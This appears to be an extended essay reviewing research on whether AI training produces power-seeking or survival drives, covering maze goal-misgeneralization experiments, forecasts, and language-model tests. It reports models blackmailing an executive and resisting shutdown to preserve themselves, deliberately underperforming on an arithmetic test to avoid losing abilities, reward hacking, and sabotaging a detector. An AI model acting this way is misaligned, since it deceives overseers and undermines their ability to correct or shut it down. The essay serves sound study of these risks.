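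Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had raised a different difficulty two years earlier in MIRI's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He uses "wanting" in a behaviorist sense, to describe what a system does without implying anything about feelings. A system that can finish a long project in a surprising world has to keep returning to its target whenever something gets in the way, and an observer would call this wanting. If Soares is right, responsive systems will look less passive as companies give them longer tasks. According to *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly grant in their book that AI has no wants of its own but argue that we can reason about it as though it did.

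Drexler proposes to handle long projects by dividing the work. Some systems draw up plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and still others monitor the results. Large organizations already work like this. He adds that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some safe designs exist. This is fair as a claim about what is possible, but it doesn't establish what companies will build. If a single autonomous agent is cheaper to run than a group of systems and people, Hendrycks's argument about competition applies to the choice between them.

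Boudry's essay for Human Progress, *What Does AI Want?*, reaches a conclusion close to Drexler's by separating two meanings of "goal": the fixed drives that evolved creatures carry from one situation to the next, and the narrow targets that programs have only in a particular context. He suggests keeping an AI system's targets narrow with a rule that sets its reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown. But this rule affects only what happens in training. A system that never had a chance to resist shutdown during training would never receive the penalty, and its behavior there would fit several different goals equally well.

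### Evolution or a single lifetime

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an example of how a process can train for one thing and get another, without claiming that AI is literally undergoing natural selection. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colors or approving looks from its owner, because any of these could lead it to paint the barn. Evolution similarly "trained" people to reproduce, but when sperm and egg banks gave them the chance to have hundreds of offspring, most people weren't interested.

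Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an informal online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for one dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children born next year, with their parents' agreement. About 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30 percent said they would accept. They equate the offer with having 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes, but a parent passes on only 23 to each child, so the offer is equivalent to about twice as many. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since their followers are not typical and some people may distrust the superbeing. The poll does at least illustrate that many people don't value fitness for its own sake, which the birth records also suggest.

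The AI researcher Steven Byrnes rejected the comparison of AI training to evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code engineers write to specify how a system learns and what counts as reward. On this view, training corresponds to the learning a brain does during its life, and evolution corresponds to the engineers' search for better code. Kokotajlo's *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) similarly compares evolution to a company's trials of different models and training setups, and learning within a lifetime to the training of one model.

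Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, took the objection further in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Every brain starts learning from scratch in the world it is born into, so people today do not have brains that evolution trained in the Stone Age and then placed in modern cities. Pope argues that if modern people want different things from their ancestors, the two groups are like two systems trained on different data, not one trained system pursuing the wrong goal in a new setting. He therefore considers the change a poor example of goal misgeneralization.

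In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Pope and Alexander Turner, whose theorems on power appeared earlier, had also proposed an account of how people come to want things during their lives. They argue that genes can't easily specify a desire for something as abstract as wealth, because a brain has to learn what wealth is first. Genes can specify simple rewards, such as a sweet taste. When a child drinks juice and enjoys it, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to the juice. They call the result a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations. In their view, a person's values are made of many shards, and most people end up caring about particular things in the world rather than about reward itself.

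The choice between these comparisons greatly affects what the persistence of status-seeking proves. Take a lawyer with one child who works every weekend for a promotion. If evolution is the counterpart of training, she is pursuing something that led to descendants in the past but no longer reliably does. Her status-seeking would then be an example of an optimizing process producing a goal that has outlived its payoff, as in the training reading.

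If her own lifetime is the counterpart of AI training, the number of children she has was never her reward. Her brain responded to praise, comfort and pleasant company, and success at work still brings her these. The demographic transition broke the link between status and children, but that link played no part in her learning, so her ambition is what we would expect on the continuing-use reading. Support for the training reading would have to come from people who keep pursuing status or money after it stops bringing them anything they find rewarding. Mill's miser would be one, but the laboratory evidence for such people is weak.

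Comparing AI training with a human lifetime also weakens the view that our ambition is a relic of natural selection. The more of our ambition we learn after birth, the less reason there is to think that only natural selection could produce it. Genes may have made respect rewarding in itself, in which case the best comparison is with a developer who deliberately rewards an AI for winning approval. Training a chatbot on people's ratings comes fairly close to this.

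Yudkowsky and Soares could accept much of what Byrnes and Pope say. Even if every brain learns from scratch, natural selection set up its rewards, and the resulting minds still don't care about what natural selection was selecting for. A company that chooses a reward and hopes it produces the right goals is in a similar position. But natural selection could not adjust a child's rewards partway through development, whereas engineers can test a system during training and adjust the process. The human case therefore shows that such a mismatch can arise, but it provides little evidence about how large the mismatch will be when someone is trying to reduce it.

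Neither comparison is exact. People keep learning throughout their lives, so the lawyer might lose interest in promotions if they stopped bringing her anything. Companies often train an AI system and then use it without changing its parameters further. In that respect, what it has learned is more like an inherited taste, because experience can't weaken it until someone trains the system again.

### What training rewards

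*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that training will reward power in particular. Its lead author, Richard Ngo, doubts that goals divide neatly into instrumental and terminal ones. The paper considers a system that developers first train to predict large amounts of data and then train on many computer-based tasks, using a reward learned from human judgments. Its main rule of thumb is that, other things being equal, a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal accompanies reward.

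Many real tasks require a system to acquire resources, so training could consistently reinforce that goal. Ngo and colleagues compare this to the way people evolved to want social approval, which was correlated with fitness among our ancestors. They add that people now pursue approval on a scale their ancestors never could, for instance by seeking attention from millions of strangers on social media. A system that learned to value resources on small tasks might likewise pursue them on a much larger scale when it had the chance.

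They also give reasons for expecting power-seeking in systems that don't value power for itself, starting with instrumental convergence. Developers may penalize power-seeking to stop it, but because it often leads to outcomes that people reward, they may teach the system to do it discreetly instead. Suppose an agent gives itself access to a database it was not supposed to use and finishes a report in half the time. A supervisor who checks only the report will reward the agent for breaking the rules.

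A system that understands how developers train it has a further reason to score well, because high scores make people more likely to trust and deploy it and make training less likely to change its goals. Ngo and colleagues call scoring well for such reasons deceptive alignment, and argue that it could keep reinforcing whatever long-term goal the system has. This process would not favor a desire for power over any other long-term goal, such as making paper clips. Only their argument about resources implies that training itself could make power an end. Their other arguments describe systems that want power because it is useful, which is the continuing-use reading applied to machines.

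Varied training would remove many accidental connections between reward and other things, as Ngo and colleagues agree. But it might strengthen the connection between reward and resources, because resources, unlike a location in a single game, are useful in many different tasks. However, varied training will also include tasks in which gathering more resources wastes time. A system that sought resources only when they helped would do best across all of these tasks, and would have no need to want them otherwise. Similarly, in Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent that understands what leads to success gains nothing from a separate taste for the means.

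### Kokotajlo's forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested why training might produce such a taste anyway. His April 2025 forecast, written to accompany AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, concerns a fictional system called Agent-3 that can do all the work of a research engineer. Agent-3's developers train it mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and to a lesser extent to follow a written specification of how it should behave.

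Kokotajlo describes how an instrumental goal could become terminal in such a system. At first, Agent-3 gathers information and resources because it has worked out that they will help it be a useful assistant. But working this out every time takes computation and occasionally gets in the way, so training gradually weakens that step until the system gathers resources without considering what they are for. This explains why valuing resources for their own sake might be useful even to a system that could reason its way to the same behavior. The account is plausible but isn't an experimental result. It seems most likely to hold where resources help almost every time, because where they often don't, a system that skipped the reasoning would earn less reward.

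The forecast sorts Agent-3's possible goals into six categories. Power falls under "proxies and/or instrumentally convergent goals," which covers anything that correlated with reward in training, such as a desire for resources or a desire, learned from video games, to make scores go up. Kokotajlo and two colleagues, listed as Thomas and Eli, each estimated how likely each category was to feature prominently in a true account of the system's behavior.

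| Kind of goal | Daniel | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and convergent goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other goals | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because a system can have several kinds of goals at once. The figures for proxies and convergent goals are high, but they don't give the probability that Agent-3 will want power, because the forecast does not separate systems that want power from systems that only like high scores. The estimates are also guesses, as Kokotajlo stresses, and the three forecasters disagree widely on some questions. For example, Kokotajlo thought reward itself was as likely as not to be an important goal, while Thomas put the probability at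 5 percent.

Kokotajlo raises two objections to this category himself. One is that countless things go along with reward in training, so it would be odd if a system settled on something as specific as a convergent goal, such as power or resources. One could reply that resources help in many tasks while most proxies work in only a few, but this only makes resources a better candidate than most.

The other objection is that the goals developers intend are good proxies for reward too. A system that honestly tries to be helpful will usually earn a high reward, so training might produce that goal instead. I find this objection harder to answer because it relies on the same premise as the argument for power, that whatever goes along with reward is likely to become a goal. The best reply is that training may reward some departures from the intended goals. For instance, if people or other AI systems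 judge honesty by a quick inspection, seeming honest will be rewarded more than being honest whenever the two conflict. The intended goals would then be slightly worse proxies than they appear. Whether a desire for resources would be a better proxy depends on how often the tasks reward gathering them.

All three forecasters also thought it at least 80 percent likely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a system gathers resources and keeps its options open except when this obviously conflicts with its official goals, when it follows those instead. He thinks many people behave similarly, ruling out what clearly violates their principles and then choosing whatever brings them the most happiness, status, wealth or power. Such a system could follow its specification in every clear case and still favor power in the many cases that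 the specification doesn't settle.

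## Game-playing agents that kept collecting a useless means

In 2019 Matthew Barnett proposed a game to test whether training can produce a drive that persists after it stops being useful. An agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it reaches, each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest brings reward. During training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent does well by looking for keys. Barnett wanted to then make keys plentiful and chests scarce, and see whether the agent would still collect keys it had no use for. He compared this behavior to people's craving for calories, which were scarce for our ancestors but are now easy to get.

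In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved them to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In a maze with four chests and eight keys, four of the keys are useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though this only delayed their reward. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the icons at the top of the screen that showed the keys it already had, while chests remained unopened.

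The result fills a gap in the case for the training reading. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the agent got stuck on a means because its reward was wrong. Here the reward was right, since keys never earned the agent anything, but it still came to pursue them. Natural selection played no part, because no agent reproduced or competed with another. LeCun and Zador's argument requires that only natural selection can create a drive for something useful, but training created this simple one without it. However, the maze contains nobody to dominate and nobody who might switch the agent off, so collecting keys is very different from seeking power over others.

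### Counting keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues describe the key-collecting and show it on video, but the only measurement they give for it is average reward, which was much lower in the mazes with many keys. Lower reward is weak evidence of key-collecting, because an agent that got lost would also get less reward. Other researchers have since counted what agents collect.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a game in which an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Shields are useful only while there are monsters, so once the monsters are gone the best strategy is to collect apples. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters are almost always around. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters. It then shifted somewhat toward apples, but still collected shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents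 trained on longer games picked up shields at that stage about as often as an agent moving at random.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the key game with three keys and ten chests in most training mazes, and ten keys and three chests in the test mazes. An agent can open at most three chests in the test mazes, so carrying more than three keys suggests that it is collecting too many. The agents that earned less in these mazes also carried more keys on average, while still doing well in mazes like those they had trained on. This confirms the earlier description. However, the game ended once the agent had opened every chest it could, so the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would keep collecting keys afterwards.

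### Why the agents learned to collect keys

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to new situations, because otherwise the agent memorizes a sequence of moves and fails when the maze changes. A proxy must also track the reward during training but stop tracking it in the new situation. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but the agent might still learn the intended goal.

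Which goal an agent learns depends partly on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were a more frequent signal than chests, since an agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest. They cite Singh and colleagues, whose simulated agents did better when rewarded for the means. But the key agents received no such reward, so the comparison is loose, and the explanation remains untested. A simpler explanation may be enough. In training there was nearly always another chest to use a key on, so an agent that took every key lost almost nothing and did not need to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

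It is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to go by color. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports later maze experiments in which shape usually mattered more than color. If researchers cannot tell in advance whether an agent will follow color or shape, they should also use some caution when predicting that it will pursue resources.

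### How much contrary experience prevents it

In CoinRun, agents ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. They became much better at going for the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2 percent of training levels.

Agents in the rebuilt game kept misgeneralizing until about 10 percent of their training mazes had surplus keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a small share may not be enough. If 1 percent of training mazes have surplus keys, and an agent that hoards keys earns nothing in those mazes, it still earns 99 percent of the best possible average. If training gets agents only to within 2 percent of the best, it may well not correct the hoarding.

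Hoarding reduces the agent's reward by much less than that. In this game, each step of delay lowers a chest's value by a tenth of a percent, so by our calculation a 20-step detour lowers the reward from each later chest by about 2 percent, unless the agent runs out of time. This small penalty can't fully explain why keys needed more contrary examples than the coin. A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner of a maze also needed about 10 percent contrary examples, even though it earned nothing if it went to the wrong place. In a third game 1 percent was enough, so the share evidently varies a good deal between games.

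For a drive toward money, the counterpart of a misplaced coin would be a training task in which more money doesn't help. For example, an agent that runs a simulated shop might start some games with all the money it needs and lose time whenever it applied for a loan. Varied training will include some such tasks, but the experiments with keys suggest that a few may not be enough. Taking the loan would also have to lower the agent's reward. In most real projects spare money does little harm, so an agent that raised too much would earn nearly the same reward as one that raised the right amount.

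Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to give rare examples more weight. They measured an agent's regret, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's own score. They proved that an agent whose worst regret is as low as possible cannot misgeneralize within the range of mazes available in training. In practice, a program looks for mazes where the agent's regret is high and trains it on those more often. A hoarding agent has high regret where keys are plentiful, so it gets more practice there. The strongest version of this method was robust in all three games, even when only one training maze in 100,000 would have exposed the wrong goal.

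That version had an unrealistic advantage, because it calculated the best possible score exactly, by comparing 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect keys and open chests. A more practical version, which used the highest score the agent had reached in a maze, did worse than ordinary training in the key game. Chests are rare in mazes with surplus keys, so agents seldom reached a high score there by luck, and the program underestimated how much they lost by hoarding. Developers would face a similar problem with money, since they would have to know how well an agent could have done with less of it.

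*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) instead has the agent work out for itself that its training fits two goals. One agent showed a person images of both goals and asked which was right, so it needed only one answer. A more cautious agent received no further information about the reward and tried both to reach the coin and to get to the right-hand end of the level. Asking could also work for resources. Pursuing both goals would not help much, because an agent unsure whether chests or keys matter would go after both and still collect every key.

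### Habit or goal

The key agents may have had a habit of moving toward anything that looked like a key, rather than a terminal goal of having keys. They tried to reach the on-screen icons for keys they already owned, which suggests a habit because reaching the icons could not get them more keys. But the agents also found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen, so they had learned more than a fixed series of movements.

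Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell goal-directed behavior from other behavior. It asks whether an agent's path τ is better explained by some goal R or by a fixed rule d for reacting to its surroundings:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals,

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules,

where η is how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the agent earns little reward in the new setting but the first number is on average larger than the second, it counts as misgeneralizing its goal. They checked this on paths they had constructed themselves in an empty grid. A path that led to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had about 7 percent.

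They did not apply the calculation to the key agents, and they say it quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. It also wouldn't settle the question here, because in their version a fixed rule can react only to the square directly in front of the agent. A habit of walking toward any key in view would look like a goal.

An outcome-devaluation test, which psychologists have used on rats and people, would show more about why an agent collects keys. Experimenters could give a trained agent a supply of keys in a room that has chests but no loose keys, and subtract reward for each chest it opens until it avoids them. They would then switch off learning and return the agent to the ordinary mazes. An agent that collects keys in order to open chests should leave the keys alone. If it collects as many as before, it is acting from habit or values keys for their own sake.

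A further test could help separate those two. Suppose the agent has also learned to press a button that opens a door, but has only found chests behind such doors. Experimenters could put useless keys behind one and see whether the agent presses the button to get them. If it combined the two skills this way, habit would be a much less likely explanation. None of the experiments described here included either test.

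The agents may not have had a single goal. Each consisted of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 trials and kept going right. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin.

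### Whether retraining removes an old preference

Langosco and colleagues' agents learned nothing during the test, so they had no chance to find out that surplus keys were useless. Their key collecting therefore doesn't refute the continuing-use reading, which allows time for learning.

To see what happens when agents do learn something new, Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of one color and shape, then retrained most of them on a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Each agent's choices were mostly consistent. In about 90 percent of the pairs not used to set the scores, a single score for each object predicted which one the agent reached first more often. After retraining, agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first object, even those the second object lacked.

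Their explanation is that each round of training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level and spreads the increase over that object's features. Suppose this level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that learns to find a blue cross will value blue at 1 and crosses at 1. If its next goal is a red cross, it already values that object at 1 because of its shape. It needs only 1 more, so it adds 0.5 each to red and to crosses. It now values blue at 1 and red at only 0.5. The preference for blue survives because nothing in the second round lowers it, and red gains less value because the agent already valued crosses.

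Real agents fit this pattern less neatly. A version of the model that ignored the order of training predicted their choices almost as well as the full one. Brown and Young also used only one kind of small network and trained each agent only once. A larger limitation here is that the second round of mazes contained only the new object, at least for the agents in this comparison, so a preference for blue did not reduce their reward. Both objects had also brought reward directly, so neither was a means. The missing experiment would train agents while keys are scarce, continue training them while keys are plentiful and collecting them wastes time, and measure how long the collecting lasts.

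A useless object can also attract an agent that never trained on the game. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in small grid worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But a useless object that merely resembled a goal also influenced its behavior. The paper conjectures that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not always override this association.

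## Language models and the search for a drive for power

The game-playing agents learned only from rewards. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn first from text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next words in an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people. During post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and reward it for doing tasks well. If a language model acts as though it wants power, the cause may be what people wrote or what developers rewarded. A capable model may also work out for itself that power would help with its current task.

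Most of the evidence concerns models that resist being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking. This proxy is imperfect because a person can want to stay alive without wanting to control anybody.

### Four explanations for the same behavior

Suppose a language-model agent runs a small online shop and keeps asking for a larger budget. It may need the money to restock, which would make money a means to the assigned task. It may be imitating human text, in which ambitious managers often ask for more money. It may be pursuing a high score, having learned that shops with larger budgets get better ratings. Or training may have made money a terminal goal, so that the agent would ask for more even if it had nothing to buy and no one was rating it.

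The continuing-use reading predicts that models will seek power as a means to their tasks, and the training reading predicts that some will come to seek it as a terminal goal. Researchers can tell the two readings apart by finding out what makes the power-seeking stop.

| Explanation | What should reduce the behavior |
|---|---|
| Means to the assigned task | Finishing the task, or making clear that something else matters more |
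| Imitation of human text | Changing the text the model learns from, or the story its situation resembles |
| Pursuit of a high score | Making the behavior lower the score |
| Terminal goal fixed by training | None of the above, only further training |

The explanations can also combine. A model might learn from novels that people under threat resort to blackmail, and then use blackmail to finish its task. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges two criticisms of work in this area: behavior that looks alarming often has a harmless explanation, and nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use, because researchers find it by deliberately searching for it.

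### What models learn from human writing

Language models learn from the writing of people, whose drives were shaped by evolution. People write about fearing death, competing for promotions and getting even with rivals, and a model can't predict such text well without learning when people do these things. Natural selection may therefore influence how a machine behaves even though the machine never reproduced. This doesn't challenge the relic reading's account of human drives, but it weakens the reassurance that LeCun and Zador drew from that account. They argued that AI never needed a survival instinct because it did not evolve, but a machine can copy a drive that it had no evolutionary reason to develop.

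There is some evidence of such copying. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts produced more self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributed this to how often pleading and fear appear when people write about survival. But the experiment measured only the models' writing, not their actions, and it included no comparison model trained on different text.

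Fortune (2026) covered a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be following human patterns, since people protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also suggested that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A simple drive for self-preservation would not explain the result, because a model does not protect itself by protecting another.

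What people write about AI may influence language models more than what people write about themselves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including stories about evil machines. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

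The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, separately for scenarios that the invented documents covered and scenarios they did not.

| What the model read about AI | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
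|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would pick the bad action half the time, and the model trained on ordinary text picked it only slightly less often, so it is a stretch to say that the web had taught it to want power. Reading about well-behaved AI made a model choose the bad action much less often, even in scenarios the documents did not cover. The effect lasted after all four models went through the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model given extra good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

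The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so we can't assume that larger ones would act the same way on real tasks. The filter also left ordinary human ambition in the text, and we can't tell from the study how much of the remaining misbehavior came from that. Still, the results restore some support for the relic reading. If models pick up drives from text, developers can change the source of those drives, which is impossible for drives that humans inherited through natural selection.

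### The blackmail scenarios

The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in 2025. They had each model handle email for a fictional company, usually with instructions to serve American interests. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

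The models' written reasoning often treats survival as a means. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which the model makes almost the same argument as Russell's coffee robot. It reasons that it must prevent its shutdown because shutdown would end its ability to pursue its primary goal, serving American interests.

Another version of the test is harder to explain this way. Lynch and colleagues told models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, so shutting down the old model would not endanger its task. Many models still blackmailed someone. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict, none did. If the threat of replacement alone is enough to prompt blackmail, then either the model values its survival or something about the situation prompts it to act as though it did.

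Boudry prefers the second explanation. In his Human Progress essay, he argues that Claude was continuing a story, using what it had learned about how scheming people behave. He finds the setup ham-fisted because every detail points toward blackmail, and sympathetic colleagues mourn the model as though it were a friend about to die. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who compares a model placed in a story about a rogue AI to one placed in a romance novel, since each produces text that fits the story.

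Lynch found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55 percent of the time when it wrote that it believed the situation was real, but under 7 percent of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test. We might expect the reverse if the model were knowingly writing fiction, but Boudry's explanation does not require the model to know that it is telling a story. A character in a thriller believes that the threat is real, and a model continuing the thriller would write that belief down too.

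Anthropic's researchers have since come to a view close to Boudry's. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the blackmail: post-training meant to make Claude harmless had accidentally encouraged it, training for other abilities had generalized badly, or safety training had left gaps in which the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Most of the safety training was ordinary conversations, while in the blackmail scenario the model acted on its own with email tools. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself.

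Several experiments support them. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though it were no longer playing the character its developers had trained. Further training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

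Explaining the reasons for good behavior also worked better than demonstrating it. Across three scenarios, examples in which the AI simply refused to misbehave reduced bad behavior from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that included reasoning about ethics reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well.

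This is good evidence that text can change the behavior, but a remedy can work without undoing the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that misbehavior kept declining during reinforcement learning, which they take as evidence that rewards hadn't produced it. However, they ran that training on tasks chosen to make models harmless, so we can learn little from it about rewards for finishing long, difficult tasks, where we would expect the misbehavior to start if training caused it. I think imitation is the best explanation of the blackmail so far, with the assigned goal giving the model a further reason, but these experiments don't rule out that training on other tasks contributed.

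People have also read too much into similar tests. In a 2025 lecture, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot copying itself to another server and said it "really doesn't want to be shut down." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, in which researchers told the model that it had to achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he replied with the argument from instrumental convergence. That argument gives no reason to think a model would care about survival once it had met the goals people gave it.

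### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a simpler conflict. Each model worked on a series of math problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade's Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models this way. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials so they could keep answering problems.

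When the researchers told models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent after the researchers explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 percent only when they said that the instruction took priority over any other.

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought the models might not know which instruction to follow. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe running each version of a similar test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down, so a model that first tried to hand in its answers early failed. This standard is much stricter than Palisade's, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

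| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown comes first | 100% |
| The same, with news that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. If Gemini had a strong wish to survive, it should have resisted when told that a newer model would replace it, even after finishing the math problems. LeCun had predicted that a coffee-fetching robot would lose interest in staying on once it had delivered the coffee. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all fit that prediction here. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, by our calculation, and the researchers allow for a mild preference for survival that this test is too noisy to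 detect.

Palisade's researchers agree that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive. But they dispute that clear instructions solve the problem, since some models still resisted when given Palisade's own wording. Google DeepMind's team also tried that wording and found that it worked less well than their own. So the models are very sensitive to how people phrase an instruction. This makes them hard to trust, but we would not expect it if they had a robust drive to survive.

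A reader replying to Google DeepMind's post argued that a model recognizes that avoiding shutdown is useful but for now gives more weight to following explicit instructions, so "ambiguity" misses the point. He added that developers can forbid one harmful shortcut at a time, but a more capable model will find others that nobody thought to forbid. One of the researchers answered that the results show only narrow instrumental reasoning, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. He saw no evidence that reinforcement learning had given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The reader replied that the narrow reasoning was what had worried him, because it applies to so many tasks.

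Both positions treat survival as a means, so neither supports the claim that models have survival as a terminal goal. They disagree about how often models will find that resisting shutdown helps, and whether they will have been given an instruction that stops them. Thorstad is less worried, noting that the problem occurred largely in one of the thirteen models, that Palisade studied a single task, and that no serious harm was at stake. He adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so it won't necessarily try to survive just because survival helps with one of them.

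A model might try to avoid things other than shutdown. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Gerson and Aditya, March 2026) describes a test adapted from Apollo Research. A model reads that if it scores above 50 percent in arithmetic, its developers will not release it and will remove some of its abilities. DeepSeek-R1 can score close to 100 percent, but it scored 50 percent or less in about 60 percent of trials, which looked like self-protection.

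R1's reasoning suggested that it had misunderstood the instructions. They said that the researchers wanted to find out whether they could release the model, and R1 often concluded that the researchers wanted it to score low. After Gerson and Aditya clarified what the user wanted, low scores fell to between 4 and 7 percent, close to the rate of ordinary mistakes. The same changes reduced o3's rate from about 32 percent to zero, but Gerson and Aditya are less sure why, because they could not see o3's full reasoning. The changes also marked the threat as for developers only or moved it to a less prominent place, so some of the drop may have come from making the threat easier to ignore. The test is worth repeating with clear instructions and the threat still in plain view.

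### Cheating for a high score

A model can also seek access or influence as a way to raise its score. Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that developers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing what the tests are supposed to check. The question is whether a model that learns to do this also develops goals beyond a high score.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about deceiving its developers. When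 researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

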